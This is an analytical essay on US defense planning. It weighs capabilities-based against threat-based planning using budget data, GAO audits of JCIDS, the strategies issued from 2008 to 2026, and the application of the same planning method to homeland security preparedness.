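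This is a good answer to anyone who wants to predict the next war, but Fitzsimmons asked only for a judgment about which kinds of war are more likely than others. The Pentagon sometimes made such judgments quite well. At the October 2004 workshop, officials thought irregular challenges were more likely than traditional ones, but most of the studies were still about traditional war. They had a usable estimate of likelihood and did not act on it, so excessive doubt about prediction can hardly have been the problem in that case.

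*Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (Fitzsimmons, 2019) later examined two decades of the department's formal scenario work. It found that this work had helped most with developing particular capabilities and programs, and had influenced strategic decisions less than its designers intended. That partly fits Fitzsimmons's earlier worry, since leaders must have made the larger choices on some other basis, but it does not show that an emphasis on uncertainty was the reason.

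### Public support

General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, said the armed forces had "perhaps" "divorced" themselves from public support when they gave up threat-based planning. On this view, voters will pay for protection from an enemy they can name but not for something as vague as capabilities.

Some polling fits the remark. *An Undisciplined Defense* (Conetta, 2010) cites Gallup surveys in which support for higher defense spending was greater in the two years before the September 11 attacks than in the two years after, and fell significantly further after that. But spending was climbing steeply by then, so people who had wanted an increase were getting one. The government could also name a well-known enemy throughout those years, and few voters can have known or cared which planning method the Pentagon used.

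In 2008 Congress gave the Defense Department its largest budget since at least 1948, after adjusting for inflation. If the public's dislike of vague capabilities had mattered much, capabilities-based planning should have held budgets down, but the most common complaint about it is that it raised them.

### Why it might raise budgets

Planners preparing to halt a particular army can estimate how many vehicles they must destroy, work out what force would do it, and stop there. Without a named enemy, their analysis has no clear stopping point. Carl Conetta, of the Project on Defense Alternatives, explained that planners can always think of another scenario and can never be certain how much capability each one requires. He added that a force designed to do fairly well in many wars will often be poorly suited to the war that comes. The department then has to buy more, as it did with MRAPs.

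Conetta also thought the approach helped the services protect what they already had. When planners judge a weapon by its contribution to the whole force, across both likely and unlikely wars, they find it hard to say what that weapon alone is worth. They can then find a place in the force for almost any weapon, and the programs with the most established backing get theirs first. Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defense, was blunter. USNI News quoted her as saying that capabilities-based planning meant officials no longer knew who the enemy was but wanted "really big weapons programs, anyway". The National Defense Panel had made a similar charge against the two-war rule, although that rule did name enemies.

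Davis tried to guard against runaway costs by writing the budget into his definition, and he explicitly ruled out unlimited spending. In his account, officials weigh strategy against money, repeatedly ask how much is enough, and settle on a budget that is always smaller than defense planners would like. But the method does not produce that figure. All six proposals in his scorecard improved the force, so a planner with no spending limit would buy them all for $4.2 billion. The planner has to choose among them only if somebody else sets a limit. Capabilities-based planning can therefore help a defense secretary spend a fixed budget well, but it does little to discourage requests for a larger one.

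### What happened to spending

Conetta separated the cost of military operations abroad from the rest of the department's money, which officials call the base budget. The table gives his figures in billions of inflation-adjusted 2010 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Whole budget | Base budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 361.5 | 356.5 |
| 2001 | 398.8 | 376.9 |
| 2003 | 529.8 | 442.7 |
| 2008 | 696.5 | 503.1 |

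The whole budget grew by 93 percent in ten years and the base budget by 41 percent. Conetta calculated that the department received a total of about $2.1 trillion above the 1998 level from 1999 to 2010. The wars and related operations took 52 percent of that, and the remaining trillion went to the base budget. Wheeler (2010), in *Tea Party Nightmare*, described a similar split since 2001, with more than a trillion dollars for the wars and another trillion added to the base budget. He complained that the forces had become smaller, older and less ready despite the extra money. The two counts are not entirely independent, because Conetta had thanked Wheeler for comments on his study.

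The critics are right, then, that the wars do not explain the whole increase, but the timing fits their argument less well. Spending was already rising before the 2001 review, though this early growth made up only about $20 billion of the $147 billion that the base budget gained by 2008. Another $66 billion came between 2001 and 2003, more than in the following five years. Davis published his procedure in April 2002, and JCIDS started in June 2003, when most of that fiscal year was over. The fastest growth therefore came before the department had a working process for capabilities-based planning. The September 11 attacks explain that growth better. The new doctrine may have made it easier to justify requests for money, but the Pentagon had little need for extra justification in 2002.

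Starting from 1998 also makes the increase look larger, because that year's budget was the lowest since the end of the Cold War. Spending on research and new equipment was about a third lower in the 1990s than in the 1980s. The services were putting off replacing old aircraft and vehicles, so some of the later growth would have come under any planning method.

A new way of choosing weapons should affect research and procurement most directly. Those two accounts received about $580 billion of the trillion added to the base budget, or 27 percent of the whole surge. Some of that money replaced worn-out equipment, so the share the doctrine could have caused by encouraging new weapons is probably well below 27 percent. The figures lend some support to Peters's complaint about flood insurance. About 95 percent of the added research money was in the base budget, which suggests that most of it went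 to future weapons and little to the urgent problems of the two wars.

Conetta himself gave capabilities-based planning a fairly small part in the rise in spending and discussed it in an appendix. He put more weight on the ambitious goals that presidents of both parties adopted after the Cold War, when they wanted a smaller military to be active in more places and ready for more kinds of mission. He also blamed what he called "discordant modernization", in which the services improved their traditional weapons, developed revolutionary ones and bought equipment for the current wars at the same time, and nobody made them choose. The Navy, for example, retired its battleships but tried to modernize almost every other type of ship and aircraft while adding several new ones.

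The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were themselves unusually expensive. By Conetta's count, they had cost $792,000 for each person deployed for a year, compared with $256,000 in Vietnam. A volunteer army has to raise pay to keep people in during a long war. The Pentagon also hired many contractors and had to buy new fleets of vehicles. Better planning might have avoided some of the spending on vehicles.

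Between 1986 and 2006, the United States' share of world military spending rose from 28 to 41 percent, while the share of its adversaries and competitors fell from 42 to 16 percent. This is the best evidence that American spending no longer matched the threat. A planner who sized American forces against those they might have to fight would struggle to explain a budget above the Cold War average. But most of this gap opened before 2001. For much of the 1990s, when the Pentagon planned against Iraq and North Korea by name, the American share was already 31 to 33 percent and the adversaries' share 18 to 20 percent.

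### Weapons programs

Audits of weapons programs test this more closely, because JCIDS was supposed to find redundancies and help the department choose among programs. In March 2008 GAO reported that the department's planned spending on major weapons had doubled since 2000, from $790 billion to $1.6 trillion, while the number of programs had risen from 75 to 95. The 2000 programs had cost 6 percent more than first estimated, compared with 26 percent for the 2007 programs. The 2007 programs were also 21 months late on average.

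Cost growth of this kind means that officials underestimated a weapon's price, which is a different fault from buying weapons nobody needs. GAO mainly blamed the habit of starting development before engineers had solved the hard problems. Of the programs it assessed, 88 percent had begun development with immature technology, and 63 percent had changed their requirements after development started. The 2001 review may have encouraged early starts, since its planners had called it risky to pass up a new technology for lack of a threat. But the habit predated the review. The Army had started the Comanche helicopter with the Soviet Union in mind, and Zakheim called it a "quarter-century" scandal because the Army had worked on it for that long without fielding it.

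GAO's September 2008 audit of JCIDS found that the cost of finishing all major programs rose from about four times their annual funding in 2000 to almost six times in 2007. The remaining cost was $367 billion in fiscal 2002, $716 billion in 2003 and $927 billion in 2007. More than 60 percent of the increase from 2002 to 2007 came in the first year, and GAO's chart marks the start of JCIDS in the year after that, so the new process cannot have created most of the backlog. It did not reduce the backlog either, and the number of major programs rose from 77 to 93 once JCIDS was running.

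The audit is more critical of the department's failure to set priorities. Officials told GAO that they made choices about the features within a single proposal but did not rank proposals across different kinds of mission. For example, the special forces command wanted a new Navy transport ship to have landing space for a V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Adding it would have required a redesign and delayed the ship by several years. The joint council agreed that the need was valid, approved the ship without the landing space and asked for a study. This was a sensible decision about one ship, but nobody had to decide whether the ship mattered more than a radar or a brigade.

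It was often too late to refuse a proposal by the time it faced a serious review, because the service concerned had already found the money and gathered supporters. GAO had earlier found that 80 percent of the programs it examined entered development without any major review beforehand. Successful companies that GAO studied turned down or postponed weak product ideas much earlier.

These findings are the strongest support for the budget critics. Davis's method depends on somebody choosing among capabilities, but the Pentagon built a process that almost never required anyone to choose. The older system, which planned against named enemies, was no better at making the services choose. GAO noted that when the services developed weapons to counter specific threats, they often duplicated one another's work and left important gaps.

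### Spending against named enemies

The defense budget grew faster when the Pentagon had a named enemy, which is evidence against the claim that lacking one raised spending. Between 1975 and 1985, with the Soviet Union as the bounding threat and no large war to pay for, the budget rose by 57 percent after inflation, compared with 41 percent for the base budget between 1998 and 2008.

Spending has also risen since 2018, when the Pentagon returned to planning mainly against named countries. Congress provided about $700 billion for national defense in fiscal 2018, including nuclear weapons work outside the Pentagon. The Trump administration requested about $1 trillion for fiscal 2026, and in January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion in 2027. Inflation accounts for much of the rise to $1 trillion but very little of the proposed increase to $1.5 trillion.

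Part of the 2026 defense budget depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget laws by a simple majority. *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac* (2025), an analysis of that budget, warned that new weapons programs first funded this way would probably stall or fail unless Congress went back to normal budgeting. It also criticized the department for favoring innovation over existing weapons that could help deter an enemy soon. Critics had said much the same about Rumsfeld, so the department seems to have kept its preference for future technology even after it returned to planning against a named enemy.

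Planning against a named enemy does not always limit spending either. *Managing National Security* (Deutch and Fedor, 2026) discussed several recent reports that concluded the United States was unprepared to face Russia and China, possibly allied with each other. One, from a commission on nuclear strategy, ended with 22 pages of recommendations. These included dozens of candidate programs that would raise spending, but no cost estimates. Hoffman found a similar gap between aims and means in proposals to bring back the two-war standard when the federal government owed $36 trillion.

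The charge that capabilities-based planning raised spending is only partly right. The method gave officials no figure at which to stop, and the department neither ranked its needs nor kept to a firm limit. But the critics have not shown that spending would have been lower with a named enemy, and spending in the 1980s and since 2018 makes that doubtful. Conetta wanted the department to set requirements jointly instead of service by service, put the more probable scenarios first, and plan within budget limits that national leaders enforced. He did not ask for a return to threat-based planning.

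## The return to named threats, 2008 to 2026

Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who made mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) the Pentagon's top purchase in 2007, also turned the department away from planning around capabilities. He wanted it to prepare for "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations." In the next Quadrennial Defense Review, in 2009, planners used scenarios about specific countries to define most missions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a weapon was now unlikely to get money unless someone could tie it to a present or approaching danger.

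Gates was thinking of Iraq and Afghanistan, but his planners also found weaknesses in U.S. forces against large countries such as China. He planned to add about 20,000 soldiers to the Army. The Air Force limited its fighter numbers and moved toward drones and propeller aircraft suited to smaller wars.

### The F-22 as a test

The Air Force had said for years that it needed 381 F-22 fighters. In April 2009 Gates recommended stopping at 187, and Congress agreed that year. He based his argument on the enemies the country had or could expect. The F-22 had not flown in Iraq or Afghanistan, and in a July speech he said that China was projected to have no comparable aircraft by 2020.

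The main advantage of threat-based planning is that anyone can check its forecasts, and the forecast about China was wrong. China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight in January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing, and entered service in 2017. More F-22s might still have been a poor answer to the J-20, because they could use so few airfields in the Pacific. But the error shows a difficulty with naming an enemy, which is that planners then have to forecast how fast it will build particular weapons. Rumsfeld's planners had admitted in 2001 that they could not do this well.

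Critics of Gates's approach complained that country scenarios lead planners to focus on dangers they can already measure and pay less attention to more distant ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine agreed and recommended combining threat-based and capabilities-based planning. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, the service with the most to lose from Gates's approach, but China's J-20 stealth fighter was some evidence for its argument.

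### From two rivals to one

The next review, in 2014, treated Russia and China as both threats and potential partners, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. It also judged that the danger from al-Qaeda in Iraq had diminished. Both judgments were soon outdated, as Russia occupied Crimea and the Islamic State threatened Baghdad. The Obama administration then settled on a ranked list of threats, with Russia first, then China, North Korea, Iran and terrorism.

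James Mattis, the general who had regretted the loss of threat-based planning, became Secretary of Defense in 2017. In 2018 he issued the first National Defense Strategy (NDS), which replaced the Quadrennial Defense Review. It declared that competition between states, "not terrorism", was now the main concern, and gave China and Russia equal emphasis.

Mattis's planners had to choose between a larger force and a more modern one, and Hoffman explained that they chose modernization. They thought existing forces could probably deter a second war between 2018 and 2022, and they accepted the risk of being wrong so that they could have better weapons later. If two wars came at once, they expected the United States to manage both, as it had in the Second World War, but more slowly and at greater cost.

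The Biden administration kept this logic in 2022 and put China first. It called China the "pacing threat", meaning the rival against which the department measures its progress, and Russia an "acute threat". Russia's invasion of Ukraine forced the department to delay and rewrite the strategy. Hoffman credited the 2022 planners with far more sophisticated scenario testing than their predecessors, so naming a leading rival evidently did not stop them from examining other cases.

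The table summarizes the official rules, using Hoffman's descriptions up to 2022 and CSIS's reading of the latest strategy.

| Strategy | Main threats | Wars the force should be ready for |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 QDR | Irregular enemies, and large states such as China | Two large land campaigns, or one large air and naval campaign plus a second conflict |
| 2014 QDR | No clear leading enemy | Defeat one regional enemy, and deny a second its aims or make it pay heavily |
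| 2018 NDS | China and Russia equally | Defeat one great power while deterring an opportunist elsewhere |
| 2022 NDS | China, then Russia | Much the same as 2018 |
| 2026 NDS | Dangers to the homeland and hemisphere, then China | One war, with allies responsible for a second |

A commission that Congress appointed to examine the 2022 strategy objected that planning for one war and a deterrent did not adequately account for simultaneous conflicts. Hoffman replied that opportunistic attacks have been rare. The Soviet Union did not attack in Europe during the American wars in Korea and Vietnam, and neither Russia nor China made a major move while American troops were in Iraq and Afghanistan, until Russia seized Crimea in 2014. These cases are few, and the United States kept large forces in Europe during most of them, so they do not show what a rival would do if it saw an undefended region.

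### One scenario, and Hoffman's alternative

In March 2025, the new Trump administration issued classified interim guidance that went further than either earlier strategy. According to CSIS, it reportedly named China as the "sole pacing threat" and defined the "sole pacing scenario" as preventing China from seizing Taiwan before anyone could respond, while also defending the United States. This was close to the kind of point scenario Davis had warned about in 2002.

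The United States had good reasons to worry about a war with China over Taiwan. China's navy grew from 271 to 328 ships between 2012 and 2024, while the American navy grew from 284 to 289. American ships are larger on average, but they are spread around the world. In a series of war games about Taiwan, the United States was likely to run out of critical precision munitions in less than a week.

Hoffman agreed in June 2025 that China should be the main case, but he warned that a force designed for Taiwan would consist largely of ships, aircraft and missiles and might be poorly suited to other crises. He noted that the United States has a poor record of predicting where and how it will fight. He also opposed a return to the two-war rule, because Congress would probably not pay for it. He expected the rule to produce a force with about 70 percent of the people and modern equipment needed for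 two wars, which would not be ready for either.

He proposed "mission-based planning" instead, in which the department ranks its main missions and assigns forces and money to each. He ranked them in this order: defending the homeland, deterring aggression in Asia, modernizing the nuclear deterrent, conducting unconventional warfare and counterterrorism, deterring aggression in Europe, and making space systems more secure. He argued that a rule that counts overseas wars overlooks homeland defense, which his list puts first. He also argued that treating nuclear deterrence as a separate mission would force officials to compare its cost with that of conventional forces, and that Congress could more easily see what each mission costs.

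The European mission was also meant to keep the department from specializing too narrowly in a war at sea, because a war in Europe would need tanks and other ground forces.

Hoffman's missions resemble the "operational challenges" in Davis's procedure, since both describe jobs the forces must do, but Davis's were much more specific. Planners can calculate whether a force would halt an army within 100 kilometers, but "deter aggression in Asia" has no distance or deadline attached. Ranking the missions also doesn't determine how much money each should get. Homeland defense could cost almost any amount if it includes a national missile shield, and Hoffman reported that many experts doubt such a shield could be cost-effective. His list would help a secretary explain priorities to Congress, but someone would still have to do the supporting analysis.

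### What the 2026 strategy plans against

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025) released its *2026 National Defense Strategy* on January 23, 2026. The strategy lists four priorities: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to do more, and rebuilding the defense industry.

The department discusses China, Russia, Iran and North Korea under separate headings. It plans a "denial defense", one that would make an attack fail, along the island chain off China's coast. The document does not mention Taiwan, although Taiwan is part of that chain. The department calls Russia a "persistent but manageable" threat that European countries should handle with limited American help. To support this, it compares the combined $26 trillion economy of NATO members other than the United States with Russia's $2 trillion economy. Economic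 size is a reasonable guide to what Europe could build in ten years, but it is much less useful for judging whether Europe could stop an attack within the next year.

Most of this is threat-based planning. The department also considers intent, since it wants to concentrate on Islamist groups that both can and want to strike the United States. But parts of the strategy concern capabilities that anyone could have. The department wants to prevent "anyone, including China," from dominating the United States or its allies, and to be able to strike targets anywhere from American soil.

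The largest of these open-ended aims is Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the whole country. Unlike the interceptors in Alaska and California, it is supposed to defeat large barrages, but the strategy does not specify whose barrages or how large. CSIS reported outside cost estimates from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over two decades, depending on how ambitious the system is. This fourteenfold range illustrates how hard it is to estimate the cost of a defense without first deciding what attack it has to stop.

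The strategy also gives up the main practical benefit of naming enemies. Aspin's planners used their two wars to work out what forces they needed, but the public text of the 2026 strategy does not discuss force size or structure. CSIS was unsure whether a more detailed classified version exists. CSIS also asked why the country needs a larger defense budget if it is handing so many missions to its allies.

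Hoffman's warning applies fairly strongly here. His first two missions match the department's first two military priorities. But the department left Europe's conventional defense mainly to Europeans, along with the mission he had included to guard against overspecialization.

### The wars that came

The strategies were written for war against a great power, but the United States fought no such war between 2018 and January 2026. American forces instead fought the Houthis in Yemen, helped defend Israel, bombed Iran's nuclear sites and attacked boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. In January 2026 they seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, listed strikes in Iran, Nigeria, Somalia, Syria and Yemen against what the new strategy treats as low-priority threats.

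The Caribbean campaign is the most striking departure from plan. In March 2025, Taiwan was reportedly the only scenario that mattered. By December, the Navy had around a dozen combat ships in the Caribbean, where it normally kept one or two. They made up about 38 percent of its strength at sea. About 11,000 troops were in the region, roughly eight times the usual number. The Western Hemisphere had received little attention in earlier strategies or in President Trump's election campaign, and it became a top priority in the strategy only after the ships arrived.

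The surprise was a decision made in Washington, which no amount of intelligence about foreign enemies would have predicted. Planners have to allow for what their own president may decide as well as what an opponent may do. A wide set of scenarios helps. Davis's list had even included a campaign against Latin American drug lords, though the entry had too little detail to show how many ships to buy.

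Other evidence is more favorable to the choice of named threats. The 2018 planners named Russia, and in 2022 it began a large war in Europe. The United States did not fight in that war, but it supplied so many weapons to Ukraine that it strained its own munitions stocks. There has been no war with China, which may also mean that the preparations are working.

American forces carried out the unplanned operations with equipment bought for other purposes. B-2 bombers, which the Air Force developed to attack the Soviet Union, flew from Missouri to bomb Iran in June 2025. The main drawback was that ships and munitions used in one place were not available elsewhere. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cited a Stimson Center expert who argued that the 2026 strategy undermines its own priorities by implying that the United States can deal with major and minor threats at the same time.

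### The end of JCIDS

On August 20, 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to abolish JCIDS, the process for approving military requirements, within 120 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* quoted Admiral Christopher Grady, who chaired the council overseeing the process, as saying that JCIDS badly needed reform and that the answer had been "Let's just get rid of it".

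The complaints were much the same as in GAO's 2008 audit. William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official who had coauthored a report against JCIDS, thought its worst fault was that it separated needs from money. *JCIDS is dead. Thank God. Here's what comes next* (Greenwalt, 2025) gives the time needed to approve one document as 800 days. That seems to be an unusually slow case, since the averages in GAO's audit were less than half as long. Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel who had worked on force planning in the Pentagon, described the council as a place where each service supported the others' requirements in return for support for its own. This would explain why GAO had found no outright rejections.

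The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a November version of the order, sets out the replacement. Each service now approves its own requirements unless the law demands a joint decision. The new joint process has four parts:

- The Joint Requirements Oversight Council stops reviewing the services' documents. Once a year it ranks the "Key Operational Problems" facing the forces as a whole. One such problem might be how to keep aircraft flying from bases under missile attack.
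- A new engineering office takes the highest-ranked problems to companies and military laboratories, and runs experiments to find out which solutions work.
- The Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, chooses problems from the top of the list in each budget cycle. It can recommend starting, changing or ending programs.
- The Joint Acceleration Reserve pays for solutions the board favors. Budget officials create it by holding back part of the department's planned spending before the services divide up the rest, starting with the fiscal 2027 budget. The order does not fix its size.

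Greenwalt described the reserve as money available in the year it is spent. The order puts it in the annual budget request, so Congress still has to approve it, and the money will arrive more slowly than that description suggests.

#### Threat-based or capabilities-based?

The new process mixes threat-based and capabilities-based planning. The ranked problems are supposed to follow from the National Defense Strategy, so named countries will shape the list. But each problem describes something the forces must be able to do, and officials look for ways to do it before choosing a weapon, as Davis wanted planners to do. Although the department abolished JCIDS, which had "capabilities" in its name, it adopted two things that Davis's method requires and JCIDS had lacked: a ranking of needs across different kinds of mission and a direct link to the budget.

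The order leaves out the part of the method that deals with uncertainty. It does not require officials to test a solution against different versions of the same war, or against several different wars. If all the top problems come from a war over Taiwan, the reserve will pay for a force designed for that war.

Gunzinger considered the new system a clear improvement but found a serious omission. The order does not give a seat on the new board to the Pentagon's policy office, which writes the National Defense Strategy. Budget and Joint Staff officials could therefore interpret the strategy without the people who wrote it. He also wanted the board to compare what different weapons cost for the same effect, so that it would notice when a reusable bomber could do an expensive missile's job for less.

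Giving requirements back to the services also risks reviving the separate planning that JCIDS was meant to end. The new board can change or stop a single service's program only "by exception". If it rarely does so, most of the budget will go through a system like the one before 2003, and only the reserve will follow the joint ranking.

#### Results in 2026

Bertuca (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the department put a detailed version of the new process into effect in January 2026. Fiscal 2027 began only in October, so the reserve has had almost no time to deliver equipment to troops. So far, there is more evidence about the organization than about the weapons.

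Some of that evidence points to an old problem, the weak position of the combatant commanders. Greenwalt had warned that the new engineering office might sideline them, as JCIDS had. In October 2026, Tran's *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands* (2026) argued for putting a combatant commander in charge of a problem once the council has identified it and the department has funded it. Tran assumes that the new process will continue, and proposes giving the commanders a stronger role in it. That month, AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon's bureaucracy has resisted lasting change despite repeated reforms, which is a good reason to wait several budget cycles before judging this one.

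### Capabilities-based planning outside the Pentagon

Other countries had adopted capabilities-based planning for reasons that had little to do with Rumsfeld. Canada chose it in June 2000, more than a year before the Pentagon did. During the Cold War, Canadian planners had prepared to fight Soviet-style forces. By 2000 they saw no direct military threat to Canada and expected many small operations that would differ in their details. Their budget and forces had also shrunk.

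Canada adopted capability-based planning but had trouble carrying it out. Lieutenant-Colonel Keith Moody, in *Issues & Recommendations for Instituting Capability-Based Planning in the Canadian Forces*, found that about five years later the military had set up only two of its five planned capability teams, and that those two worked differently. He blamed a shortage of permanent staff and the habit of putting one's own service first. The Pentagon had similar trouble with far more money and people, so the Canadian military's size does not fully explain the difficulty.

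Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States wrote a joint guide to capabilities-based planning for the October 2004 workshop. The United States kept teaching the method after its own strategy had returned to named rivals. In February 2019, a year after Mattis's strategy, the Institute for Defense Analyses published a manual for foreign defense ministries under a Pentagon contract. *A Guide to Capability-Based Planning (CBP)* (Taliaferro, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) recommends threat-based planning when planners can easily recognize the threats and describe them in one or a few scenarios, and capabilities-based planning when threats are varied and uncertain. By that rule, the Pentagon could reasonably plan against China while advising Colombia, which had formally adopted the method in October 2018, to plan around capabilities.

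Taliaferro and colleagues also warned that many countries are not ready to begin. A ministry first needs clear policy guidance, a set of scenarios, skilled analysts and officers willing to plan across service lines. They called gaps in these areas "year zero" problems and thought a country might spend a long time solving them.

The method also remains part of American military education. A December reference page from the U.S. Army War College (2025) offers a workbook on capabilities-based planning that grew out of a partner army's request for a workshop. The Army's handbook for 2025 to 2027 still includes a "capabilities based assessment" among the steps for designing units.

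Experience in Central and Eastern Europe suggests that teaching a planning method does not ensure that governments will follow the plans. Young (2018), in *Stripping the Altars of Long-Term Defense Planning*, observed that countries there rarely carry out their long-term defense plans. Young managed European programs at a Naval Postgraduate School center that also helped sponsor the 2019 manual. He criticized long-term planning and budgeting in general, not capabilities-based planning specifically, and argued that multi-year plans become rigid, cut policy off from spending, and break down when budgets are uncertain.

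Young gave no count of abandoned plans, and his American examples are less convincing. He said long-term plans would protect the Crusader artillery vehicle and the B-2 bomber even if those weapons proved unsuitable in combat. But Rumsfeld canceled the Crusader, and the B-2 turned out to be essential against Iran seven years after Young wrote. The United States might have gotten rid of the B-2 if its plans had been easier to change.

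Australia moved away from capabilities-based planning as other countries took it up. Its 2023 Defence Strategic Review replaced the "balanced force", meant to handle a wide range of contingencies, with a "focused force" for the most serious military risks. Australia cut a planned purchase of infantry fighting vehicles from 450 to 129 and gave priority to long-range missiles. This is a counterexample to any claim that allies kept planning around capabilities. It is less of an argument against the method, because Australian analysts had written in 2010 that threat-based planning is appropriate when a country substantially understands the threats it faces. By 2023 the government was much more worried about China. The review also assumed that forces built for the main threats would have some capacity to deal with lesser crises, as American planners had once assumed about forces built for the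 Soviet threat.

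## The same idea in homeland security and biodefense

Two American programs extended capabilities-based planning beyond conventional forces. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created after the September 11 attacks, used it to prepare states and cities for terrorism and natural disasters. The Pentagon later applied similar reasoning to disease and began seeking medical defenses that would work against germs nobody had yet identified. These programs are the closest tests of whether the method can help protect a whole society.

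### A preparedness goal for the country

In the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/Hspd-8* (2003), President George W. Bush told DHS to write a national preparedness goal for terrorist attacks, major disasters and other emergencies. The goal had to include measurable targets that balanced the size of these dangers against the resources needed to deal with them. Bush also asked for a system to assess the country's overall readiness and an annual report on the results.

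Bush tied federal money to the goal. From the end of September 2005, to the extent the law allowed, a state needed a DHS-approved preparedness strategy to receive federal preparedness grants. He intended the grants mainly to build capacity for major events, especially terrorism, and not to support everyday police and fire work.

DHS took its method from the Pentagon. Its *National Preparedness Guidelines* (2007) defines capabilities-based preparedness in Davis's words, with a few changes. In *Building a Contingency Menu*, Goss (2005) proposed that homeland security planners ask "what could the threat do?" instead of "who is the threat?" The Rumsfeld Commission had made much the same switch when it studied missiles.

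### From 15 scenarios to 37 capabilities

The president's Homeland Security Council wrote the scenario set, the National Planning Scenarios. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), 12 of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear explosion, an anthrax release, contaminated food and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

DHS listed what people would have to do in each scenario and merged the duplicates, which left about 1,600 tasks. With help from state and local officials, it picked out about 300 that were critical for saving lives, limiting damage or completing a mission. It then grouped these into 36 capabilities and called the result the Target Capabilities List. The 2007 version lists 37.

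In the influenza scenario, for example, the critical tasks included immunizing people and controlling what officials told the public. One resulting capability was "mass prophylaxis", or giving preventive medicine to a whole population. Its goal was to reach everyone affected in time to prevent deaths and injuries.

DHS did not rank the scenarios by risk. Officials told GAO that the likelihood of terrorist attacks was too uncertain, so they had concentrated on consequences. The Homeland Security Council had also left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because responders already had plenty of practice with them. Unranked scenarios are reasonable for drawing up a list of capabilities, since planners can use a nuclear explosion scenario to work out what hospitals might need, however unlikely the explosion is. But dividing a budget requires some judgment about which dangers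 deserve more money, and unranked scenarios are a poor basis for that.

Fitzsimmons warned that officials who distrust all forecasts fall back on what they already believe. DHS officials already had a priority, because Congress and the president had told the department to emphasize terrorism. DHS agencies awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, mostly to prepare for attacks. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reported complaints from state and local officials that only two of the scenarios were natural disasters. That count evidently excluded the pandemic scenario.

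GAO then compared the capabilities each kind of event would require and found that 30 of the 36 applied to both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. Rescuers search a collapsed building in much the same way whether a bomb or an earthquake brought it down. The main differences were in prevention, where every capability was specific to terrorism, since investigators can sometimes stop an attack but not a hurricane.

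This is good evidence that planners can prepare for the consequences of an event without knowing its cause. It also suggests that they need to know much more about the cause to prevent the event. But GAO counted headings on a list, and a single heading can cover very different demands. For example, "medical surge", the ability to treat a sudden rush of patients, is necessary both after a bombing and during a pandemic. After a bombing, a city can send patients to hospitals elsewhere, but a pandemic may fill those hospitals too and keep them full for months.

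### What DHS left out

*Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* (Caudle, 2005) compared the DHS program with how the United States and four allies planned their armed forces. Caudle, who worked at GAO, found that DHS lacked a clear customer. Military planners work for a combatant commander, who must carry out the mission and can say whether the forces are adequate. DHS planned for a "homeland security community" that ranged from federal agencies to individual citizens. No one commanded the whole community, and thousands of organizations owned its equipment, often without a complete inventory.

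Caudle feared that planning would become a checklist exercise. At a workshop in October 2004, state and local officials had said that the lists could easily become a legal-sounding "standard of care" for which they would be individually accountable. That gives an official good reason to complete every listed task, even if the time would be better spent finding out whether the city could cope with a disaster. Caudle also expected local politics to push each jurisdiction toward owning a full set of capabilities instead of relying on its neighbors, which would remove one of the few natural limits on what each jurisdiction buys.

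The schedule made these problems worse. The Pentagon had spent 14 years developing its list of joint tasks, while DHS expected to have a comprehensive system running within months. DHS's consultants wrote long drafts and then asked state and local officials to react. DHS also set no planning horizons, whereas Canada's military planned separately for the next five years, for five to fifteen years ahead, and for ten to thirty. All the DHS scenarios took place in the present, so a city could follow the guidance and buy equipment that would soon be obsolete.

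Caudle suggested starting with more likely hazards and building capabilities that could expand in a catastrophe, with regional and federal help for events that overwhelmed local responders. The advantage is that responders would regularly use what they bought. The approach would work less well for nerve gas or radiation, which require detectors and protective equipment rarely needed in ordinary emergencies.

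The comparison is somewhat unfair to DHS, because Caudle drew largely on the defense ministries' own documents and presentations. She advised DHS to set up a board like the Pentagon's functional capabilities boards. But those boards had not solved the same problem at the Pentagon, where they had rarely forced the services to choose between competing needs.

### Twenty years of trying to measure preparedness

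DHS had planned to sort jurisdictions into tiers by population, density and critical infrastructure, and to set performance measures for each tier. Hurricane Katrina interrupted this work in August 2005. Planners had included a major hurricane among the 15 scenarios, but DHS had not published even an interim version of its goal until that March. In 2006 Congress assigned the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of DHS, to build a national preparedness system, and required the target capabilities to be specific, flexible and measurable.

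In *Measuring Disaster Preparedness*, Jenkins (2011) told a Senate committee on GAO's behalf that FEMA had not completed measures for the 37 capabilities on its list and had no clear date for doing so. In late 2009, FEMA had issued a guide describing the list as a planning tool, not a set of requirements. It had also abandoned two attempts at measurement. Cost-to-Capabilities was meant to help officials direct grants toward the most important capabilities, but FEMA could not find a way to measure improvement. The Gap Analysis Program depended on information that states did not always have the resources to supply accurately.

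By then, Congress had appropriated more than $34 billion for preparedness grants for fiscal years 2002 to 2010. Jenkins concluded that FEMA had no requirements based on established measures, so it had no basis for identifying capability gaps or deciding which to fill first.

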